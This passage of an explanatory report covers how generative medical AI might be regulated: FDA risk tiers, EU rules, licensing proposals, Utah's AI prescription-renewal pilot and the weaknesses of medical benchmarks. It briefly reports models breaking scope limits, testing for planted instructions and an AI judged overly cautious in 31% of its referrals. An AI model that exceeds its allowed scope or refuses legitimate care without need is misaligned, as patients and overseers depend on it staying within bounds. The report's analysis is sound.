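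| Drafts an insulin change for a clinician to approve | Supervised action | Severe |
| Renews prescriptions alone | Fully autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on the drug |

When a model explains laboratory results to patients, most mistakes would cause confusion or needless worry. But low haemoglobin in an older man can be an early sign of bowel cancer, and if the model describes it as common and harmless, he may not see a doctor. The role therefore falls into several risk tiers, and it may not be clear from the patient's question which one applies.

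A model that advises people with chest pain can recommend too little care or too much. If it tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home, the patient may die. If it sends everyone to hospital, it crowds emergency departments and exposes healthy people to unnecessary tests. The FDA would count both as safety failures, so a maker could not pass its review by tuning the model to recommend emergency care every time.

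A clinician can stop a wrong dose in the insulin draft, but the patient with chest pain may have nobody to check the advice. Supervised action can therefore have a lower u than information given directly to a patient, even though the insulin draft is further along the activity axis, which implies more risk. The FDA's ordering makes more sense if clinicians barely read drafts before approving them, which is plausible in a busy clinic. A maker that relies on clinician review as a safeguard should have to show how many planted errors clinicians catch.

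For **prescription renewals**, the risk depends more on the drug than on the model's autonomy. Renewing a moisturising cream carries little risk, but a safe dose of lithium depends on recent blood tests, and a model that renews it without checking them could poison the patient. An expert quoted by Medical Economics lists renewals, particularly of psychiatric medications, among the higher-risk uses where doctors should examine performance closely rather than simply trust the vendor. A hospital could set the risk tier by drug and allow autonomous renewals only for a short list of low-risk drugs.

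Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA sets no level of testing for each region of the grid, so neither the hospital nor the maker can use it to work out what evidence each role needs. The agency says only that evidence could increase with risk, and it outlines competency tests modelled on how doctors qualify, followed by clinical studies of varying rigour. A company that knows its chest-pain adviser is near the top of the grid still doesn't know whether it must run a randomised trial.

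Covington also notes that it is unclear how the grid maps onto Classes I to III. An exact match is unlikely, because the US classes depend on whether regulators know enough to write adequate controls. The chest-pain adviser could be in Class II if the FDA could write such controls, or in Class III by default if it could not. The grid also does not determine whether the laboratory explainer is a medical device.

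### How a conversation changes tier

A patient opens the laboratory explainer and asks what a low ferritin result means. The model replies that ferritin reflects the body's iron stores. The patient mentions tiredness, then shortness of breath on the stairs, then chest tightness that started that morning, and asks whether this can wait until Monday.

Any useful answer to the last question directs the patient to act or wait, and a wrong one could be fatal. The conversation has moved from the safest of the four roles to one of the most dangerous, although the patient has used the same product throughout. The earlier messages also make a wrong answer more likely, because the model may keep attributing every symptom to iron deficiency.

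Even a small chance of such a shift in each exchange can become a large one over a long conversation. If each exchange has a probability q of moving the conversation into action-directing advice, and the exchanges are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 3%, the probability is 3% for a single question but 46% for 20 exchanges. Real exchanges are not independent, and people who feel unwell probably ask for direction more often, so the figures only illustrate how much a test of single questions can understate the problem.

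The FDA is considering assessing generative AI-enabled medical devices over realistic conversations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the exclusion for decision-support software, which also depends on whether the software directs its user. A product could meet that criterion in its first answer but no longer meet it ten answers later, if it has started directing the user.

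### Three rules for a flexible product

A regulator could assign each function its own risk tier, as the FDA's grid does. The function that explains laboratory results could then be released to patients on modest evidence, while the one that advises on chest pain went through a trial. But someone has to draw the boundaries between functions, and chatbot users don't select a function from a menu. The product has to infer the right one from each message, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it misclassified 2% of 100,000 messages about chest pain as general questions, 2,000 messages would be answered by a function that nobody had tested for emergencies.

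A stricter rule would tier the whole product by its riskiest foreseeable use. This removes the sorting problem and prevents a company from avoiding scrutiny with a narrow label that nobody follows. Similarly, under European device law, a chatbot with several intended roles typically takes the status of the riskiest one. Extending that rule to foreseeable uses would put nearly every general assistant in the top tier, because people can be expected to ask about chest pain, overdoses and suicide.

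Placing a whole product in the tier of its riskiest use would delay its safer uses. An autonomous prescriber can do far more harm relative to its benefit than a tool that explains lab results, so on an expected-loss calculation it needs much stronger evidence. If the explanatory tool had to meet the same standard, patients would go without it while the maker gathered evidence about prescribing.

The remaining option is to restrict the product technically so that it cannot perform the riskier functions. This is much harder for advice than for actions, because advice consists of text. A model with no connection to the prescribing system cannot renew a prescription, whatever a user persuades it to write. But Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions did not stop GPT-4 from giving device-like advice in any of their emergency scenarios. UpDoc addressed this problem by leaving the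 dosing decision to fixed rules outside the conversation.

A strict limit on advice can also be dangerous. If a patient reports a tight chest and a product that explains laboratory results answers "I can only discuss test results", it stays within its scope but fails the patient. The FDA proposes to test whether products stay within scope under pressure, and it would also count excessive refusal as a failure.

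These points favour combining the rules. Access controls can block actions that the maker has no evidence for, and regulators can assign the remaining functions to tiers separately. Any product that discusses symptoms would also need evidence that it recognises an emergency and tells the user to get help, even if its maker offers it only for explaining test results. This last requirement follows the whole-product rule, but only for emergencies, which can come up in any medical conversation.

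### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act of 2024 also assigns duties by use, but it lists the uses instead of placing them in a grid. An AI system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed purpose. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on admission to education, marking students' work, and serving as a safety component in road traffic or the supply of electricity or water. The list also includes triage of emergency patients, so it might cover the chest-pain adviser. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if a notified body has to check the device.

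The list depends less on autonomy than the FDA's grid does. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but software that ranks job applicants for a manager is high-risk, just like software that rejects applicants on its own. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. They assess their own compliance for most listed uses, and the Act does not require a prospective trial.

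For the listed uses, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Under the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a recruiter pastes 40 CVs into a writing assistant and asks it to rank the candidates, for example, the recruiter's employer could become responsible for those duties. But the employer cannot inspect the model and may not realise that it has become a provider. The Act places separate duties on the developers of general models. US device law has no obvious equivalent rule for a patient who asks a writing assistant about chest pain.

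### Where the commenters disagree

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Industry's main concern is how the agency would use the grid. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a guide to managing risk and gathering evidence, but it does not want a device's position on the grid to determine its class or route to market. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently.

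The Chamber also warns against abrupt lines between categories, which could lead companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. Companies already seem to do this with medical device law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, said most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies sticking to administrative tasks. But clear criteria and gradual requirements are hard to combine, because reviewers need a cutoff somewhere to apply a criterion consistently. The FDA could soften the effect of cutoffs by changing the amount of evidence it requires in small steps across the grid.

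Clinicians are more concerned about who is responsible for errors. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. In the supervised column of the grid, a developer that counts a clinician's approval as a safeguard will be tempted to blame the clinician when a bad draft gets through. Making the developer responsible would give it a reason to measure how well that safeguard works.

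Some patient advocates think the FDA's grid covers too few products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The grid would not cover most of them because it grades the functions of medical devices, and companies usually keep a general assistant from counting as a device by making no medical claims for it. Regulating these products by what they do would probably require Congress to change the definition of a device.

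## Can examinations and supervised practice replace testing every use?

Licensing boards test a sample of what doctors need to know, require a period of supervised work, and infer from both that new doctors will cope with patients unlike any they met in examinations or training. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper applies this reasoning to medical devices built on generative AI. According to Innolitics's summary, examiners do not test clinicians on every scenario they might meet, and cannot test a device that accepts open-ended questions that way either.

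Examinations and supervised practice cover only a sample of cases, so they can replace testing every use only to the extent that performance on the sample predicts performance on other cases. Long experience supports that link for doctors, but regulators would have to establish it for a general AI model.

### The FDA's ten elements

The FDA's first stage is benchmarking, which here means non-clinical tests that evaluators can run in large numbers on the deployed configuration. The agency lists ten elements, and a device's intended use and risk would determine which apply.

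| Group | Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Time taken to escalate as a conversation develops, false reassurance, too little or too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and planted instructions, drift over long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is contested or out of date |
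| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, users' tendency to trust the device too much |
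| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rewording, reordered inputs and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting with tools | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a human before irreversible actions |

Some of these elements have no counterpart in a medical examination. Examiners don't ask a candidate the same question five times in different words, because a doctor who knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy will know it however the question is phrased. A model may answer correctly under one phrasing and incorrectly under another, which is why the FDA includes robustness.

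Makers would have to fix their methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever grades the answers, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics, which builds grading systems based on language models for clients, welcomes their use because expert reviewers are expensive. But a grading model from another company may have been trained on much the same text as the device and share some of its mistakes, so makers would still need doctors to check a sample of the grades.

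The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would work like a common examination and let reviewers compare products directly. That makes it more important that a high score reflects the ability it appears to measure.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not show how a device performs in real care. It therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation and ranks them by rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device.

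**Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. It puts no patient's treatment at risk and can reveal errors the device makes on untidy, real clinical records. However, because the records are fixed, evaluators can't answer the device if it requests information that nobody asked for at the time.

In a **shadow deployment**, the device runs on live cases, but the people giving care don't see its outputs. Evaluators can see whether it handles missing data and unusual patients, and can compare its advice with what the clinicians decided. They can't learn how clinicians or patients would have responded to the advice. They also need a plan for when the device detects an emergency that the staff have missed.

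In **standardised patient interactions**, trained actors play patients. The actors can repeat a case, so evaluators can test whether the device asks the right questions and escalates in time. This form exposes patients to less risk than a shadow deployment because no real patient takes part, although the FDA ranks it higher. However, real patients may never mention the symptoms that an actor knows matter to the script.

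In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from the device. They can stop a mistake if they judge the output before it reaches the patient, but can only record it afterwards. Their ratings measure a surrogate outcome, which is whether experts find the advice acceptable.

In a **prospective study**, the device influences patients' care, and researchers then follow those patients. This means its errors can harm patients, but also that this is the only one of the five that can show whether they end up better off. The FDA says it might not require such a study for every device.

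Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could determine whether a device passes. Suppose the median clinician handles 85% of cases acceptably and a panel handles 95%. A device that handles 88% would pass against the clinician but fail against the panel. The median is the fairer comparison if patients would otherwise see an ordinary doctor, but an average score can hide a group of cases in which the device does far worse than any doctor would. The FDA also acknowledges that these studies may lack the statistical power of conventional trials, and asks how large they should be.

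### Proposals for an actual licence

The FDA's approach borrows from medical training, but the agency would still authorise the AI as a device. Some academics want to license the AI itself. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device regulation suits narrow tools better than general models. One company may build a general model, another may fine-tune it and a third may add plug-ins, leaving it unclear who is accountable.

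One proposal for licensing clinical AI would ideally create a federal digital licensing board. The FDA could keep its role in assessment before release, which would spare developers 50 separate state applications, and state medical boards could handle discipline. A system would first pass tests of predefined competencies and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as a doctor does in residency. Its licence would specify its functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could withdraw permission.

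Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, focus on systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, whose certification would bind the states. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman applied the plan to a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. A licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two.

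The written examination would probably exclude few current models, since an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Most of the useful evidence would therefore have to come from the supervised period.

The two proposals also assign responsibility differently. According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for higher-risk functions and restricted licences, and shift liability to the developer as autonomy increases. This places liability on whoever can stop an error, but the developer is then least liable for the functions where errors do the most harm. Bergman puts much of the responsibility on the institution that deploys the system, which would have to validate it on its own patients. He cites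 the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as an example of how a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital.

According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites Bergman's team, Patel and Blumenthal (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), and Freyer and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025). Under another proposal, reported by RAPS, certification would come from either the FDA or a public-private national review board that could also withdraw it.

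States might not wait for a national body. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, proposes separate licences for informational and autonomous systems and sorts medical conditions into risk tiers from preventive to critical. It also declares that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Bergman would prefer the federal government to certify competence and states to handle supervision and enforcement.

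### Utah's prescription programme

Utah has been testing staged autonomy on real patients since January 2026. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let a company test a product, and has allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

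The patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine and pays $4. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

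*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are permitted. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes routine renewals as lower-risk encounters that could justify lighter scrutiny. But the permitted drugs range from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

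- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, there would be little more than one per drug. Requests will cluster on common medicines, so doctors might see no renewals for some of the others before the AI starts issuing them without review.

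Other accounts give different figures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the first threshold at 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would mean far fewer.

Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months, all from the phase in which doctors reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. When the AI declined to renew and referred the case, doctors called 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

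The 91% is the better guide because a second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both figures also depend on the information the AI collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have had no way of knowing about it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

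From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic. That share may be lower than the 72% because some requests ended early, for example when the system could not match a prescription to the patient.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient whose medicine slowly stops working may never connect this with the prescription renewal.

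In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot to stop. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may spend months or years on unsuitable treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the pilot's first phase.

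The dispute is partly about what to compare the AI with. The board described how a careful doctor handles a refill. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. When the state considered whether to require access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise looked at how much information doctors routinely have when they renew. If ordinary practice is the standard, the AI's list of questions may be an improvement.

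Utah has since approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

A bill the state drafted in November would define supervision more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the second and third phases of the Doctronic pilot would not qualify. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary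 agreement with the state, and patients could sue whoever controls such a system, including the developer, for malpractice.

### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Examinations predict how doctors will practise partly because doctors share much that no examiner tests, including years of similar training and ordinary common sense. A doctor who can manage kidney failure will also notice that a recorded weight of 700 kilograms is a typing error. A model's skills can be much more uneven. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, for example, Llama-3 recommended aspirin for an opioid overdose. Few medical students would make that mistake, so few examiners would think to test for it.

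Licensing a flawed model also endangers more patients than licensing one weak doctor, because everyone who uses the model is exposed to the same flaw. Suppose that 2% of doctors do not know about a dangerous drug interaction, and that 1,000 patients at risk from it each see a different doctor. About 20 will get an unsafe prescription. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same model, and there is a 2% chance that it misses the interaction every time and otherwise never does. The expected number of unsafe prescriptions is still 20, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. The standard deviation rises from about 4 to 140.

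A developer can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor remains recognisably the same person from week to week. A licence for a model would therefore have to specify the exact configuration it covers.

The threat of discipline also encourages doctors to be careful, because a careless doctor may lose a career. A model has no career to lose, so sanctions can work only through the companies and institutions behind it. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call licensure a clever thought experiment that could supplement or replace FDA clearance. They think it could help oversight adapt as models become more complex, but they see difficulties in defining who is responsible and in giving regulators enough expertise. Suspending a model's licence could also be harder than suspending a doctor's. A clinic can usually find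 cover for one absent doctor, but if hundreds of clinics depended on the same model, a suspension would close a service in all of them on the same day.

### What repeated examinations and a narrow scope can fix

Some of these differences work in the examiner's favour. Medical examinations are short because candidates get tired and examiners are expensive. A model can answer 10,000 cases overnight, including 50 versions of the same case, and one set of results applies to every identical copy. When evaluators find an error, the developer may be able to correct it for all users at once. A regulator that copied only the human examination would ask for much less evidence than it could get.

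Repeated examination partly addresses the problem of updates. Bressman and colleagues propose an annual re-test on updated benchmarks, along with a review of clinical results. But a re-test in January doesn't cover a new model that the developer substitutes in March, so re-tests would also have to be required when the product changes.

A narrow scope helps more, because a sample represents a small field better than a large one. In Utah the AI makes one kind of decision about fewer than 200 drugs. Examiners could test it on each drug, including the main interactions and warning signs, and then require supervised cases for the riskiest drugs before allowing the AI to act alone. They have no comparable list for an assistant that will discuss any symptom. Good performance on a sample of cases is therefore a sound basis for licensing a general model in a defined role, but a poor basis for licensing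 it to practise medicine in general.

Even a narrow licence depends on the model detecting when a conversation goes beyond what the licence covers, for instance when a patient renewing blood pressure tablets mentions a new symptom. Bergman's rural system would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its licence, and Doctronic's system refers complex cases to a doctor.

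## What does a benchmark score show?

Licensing a general AI model would probably begin with an examination, and the usual examination for AI is a benchmark. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, so developers publish scores with most new models. The meaning of a 95% score depends on which tasks the test contains, how the tester presents them, what counts as a good answer and how the tester combines the results, so the score is not a simple measure of how often a model is right.

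### From multiple choice to conversation

MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. The prompt contains the question and its options, a program compares the model's choice with the answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. Anyone can repeat the scoring because it needs no judgement. But a patient with a headache doesn't supply a list of possible diagnoses, and may leave out the most important detail.

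HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests models on open-ended conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of things the reply should or should not contain. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria.

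Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain, the score for a conversation is

points for the criteria met ÷ maximum possible positive points

and the model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

Suppose a patient reports chest tightness. The rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for plain language, and takes away 8 for suggesting that the patient wait. A model that asks about breathlessness in plain language but suggests waiting scores (6 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 10%. The same reply without the suggestion to wait scores 50%, although it still lacks the advice the patient most needs, which is to call an ambulance.

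*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points for one criterion can make up for missing another. Its own method gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of a case's 30 criteria, but a reply that meets enough of them could still get credit without including the emergency advice.

### How well the grader agrees with doctors

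Doctors could not read every reply from every new model, so HealthBench uses another model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether each reply meets each criterion. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with doctors' and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. For criteria judged as met, F1 combines the share of GPT-4.1's judgments that doctors agreed with and the share of doctors' judgments that GPT-4.1 matched. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for unmet criteria, and a perfect grader would score 1.

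The separate calculation matters because doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, but that agreement is limited. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer, more complete cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained about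 3% of the variation.

### Current scores and saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable mark that it no longer separates them. MedQA is now saturated. In April 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard scored about 96.4–96.5%, within 0.15 percentage points of each other, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

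OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench and three variants. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians, HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult examples, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
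| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Consensus scores no longer distinguish these models. OpenAI believes the main HealthBench test is also approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. Scores can level off far below 100% if some criteria are debatable or the grader makes mistakes, because even excellent replies then lose points.

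The scores in the table are adjusted for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's average reply there was 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 became 64.7. On the main test, its raw score was 56.9, slightly below the 59.8 OpenAI had earlier reported for o3, a 2025 model. Reply length alone can move the score by several points, so the lower score does not mean that GPT-6 Astra gives worse medical advice.

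### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so it does not cover HealthBench.

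Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score will not predict how well it handles larger ones. Similarly, when a medical exam question includes every fact a candidate needs, the score shows whether a model can use those facts, but not whether it would have asked for them.

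HealthBench comes closer to a real conversation, but it measures whether a reply matches what doctors consider good advice. That standard is mostly sound. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, checked the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. But agreement with guidelines is only a surrogate for what happens to patients.

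Good advice also differs between countries. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and screening rules. They graded 18 models with the adapted rubrics and with a plain translation. The models' ranking stayed similar, but the result changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the same grading. A hospital in Osaka could therefore use the translated test to choose between two models, but should not rely on it to judge a particular piece of advice.

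### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested for this in 14 current models, using 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. Each model had to reconstruct the questions from their answer choices alone. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. However, their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably does not explain most of their high scores.

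A developer can avoid the problem by testing on cases that are newer than the training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities. Of the 38 models tested, 84% did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence of contamination, but medical knowledge also changes, and letting models look up information recovered much of the loss. For a hospital, either explanation means a score on old questions overstates how well the model will handle new ones.

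Scores can also be fragile without much contamination. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that performance fell when researchers altered the questions, although their measurements suggested that the models had limited exposure to the originals. The drops in performance also did not match the pattern of measured exposure.

### The mix of cases and the set-up

A model's average score depends on the mix of routine and difficult cases in the test. Suppose a model handles 95% of routine cases and 60% of difficult ones correctly. It would score 77.5% on a test split evenly between the two, but would handle about 93% of cases correctly in a clinic where only 5% are difficult. A test made mostly of routine cases would overstate the model's accuracy at a specialist centre that sees more difficult ones.

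HealthBench Professional is deliberately unrepresentative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of its examples come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This makes the test better at distinguishing between strong models, but a score of 65 does not mean a model fails 35% of the clinicians who consult it.

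The same article shows how much a model's score depends on the product it runs in. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals. Replies that doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The product beat the doctors at writing replies that satisfy the rubric, which is only part of a doctor's job.

Outside medicine, the gap can be even larger. ARC Prize runs a test of how models handle unfamiliar environments. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, quotes ARC Prize results in which the model scored 63% with one set-up and 99% with a new software layer connecting it to the test. Mistakes in the set-up can also affect scores. OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

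### Mistakes that the grader shares or the average hides

Different graders can give the same replies quite different scores. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five possible graders with physicians on 6,853 judgements. The largest open models were too lenient, while GPT-5 was too strict and marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did.

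Developers can correct for a grader that is consistently strict or lenient, but mistakes that the grader shares with the model can stay hidden. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI and human health at a New York medical school, warned of this problem with HealthBench in HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. A rubric reduces this risk where its author anticipated the mistake. For example, a rubric can include the fact that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, so the grader doesn't have to supply it. If the rubric omits that fact and both the grader and the model treat the drug as safe, the reply loses no points.

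An average score can hide dangerous mistakes even when the grader is right. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, and that emergencies were among the weak points. Hisada and colleagues cite a separate study of 184 weighted criteria in which models most often failed those with the highest weights.

A scoring formula can hide how harmful a reply is. In HealthBench, a harmful reply can score below zero and lower the average. *LiveMedBench* raises any negative case score to zero, so a reply that could kill a patient scores no lower than a useless one.

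### Two systems that both score 95%

Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 95 out of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those that users will ask, a standard way to calculate the 95% interval (Wilson's method) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion correct, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With p = 0.95 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The true error rate could plausibly be 2% or 11%, which is already a wide range for a high-stakes role.

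Now suppose 10 of the questions describe emergencies. System A handles all 10 correctly, and its five mistakes are trivial, such as giving the wrong year for a vaccine's approval. System B gets every routine question right but tells five of the 10 emergency patients to stay at home. Both systems have the same score and interval. Over 10,000 similar conversations, each would make about 500 mistakes, but nearly all of B's could be fatal.

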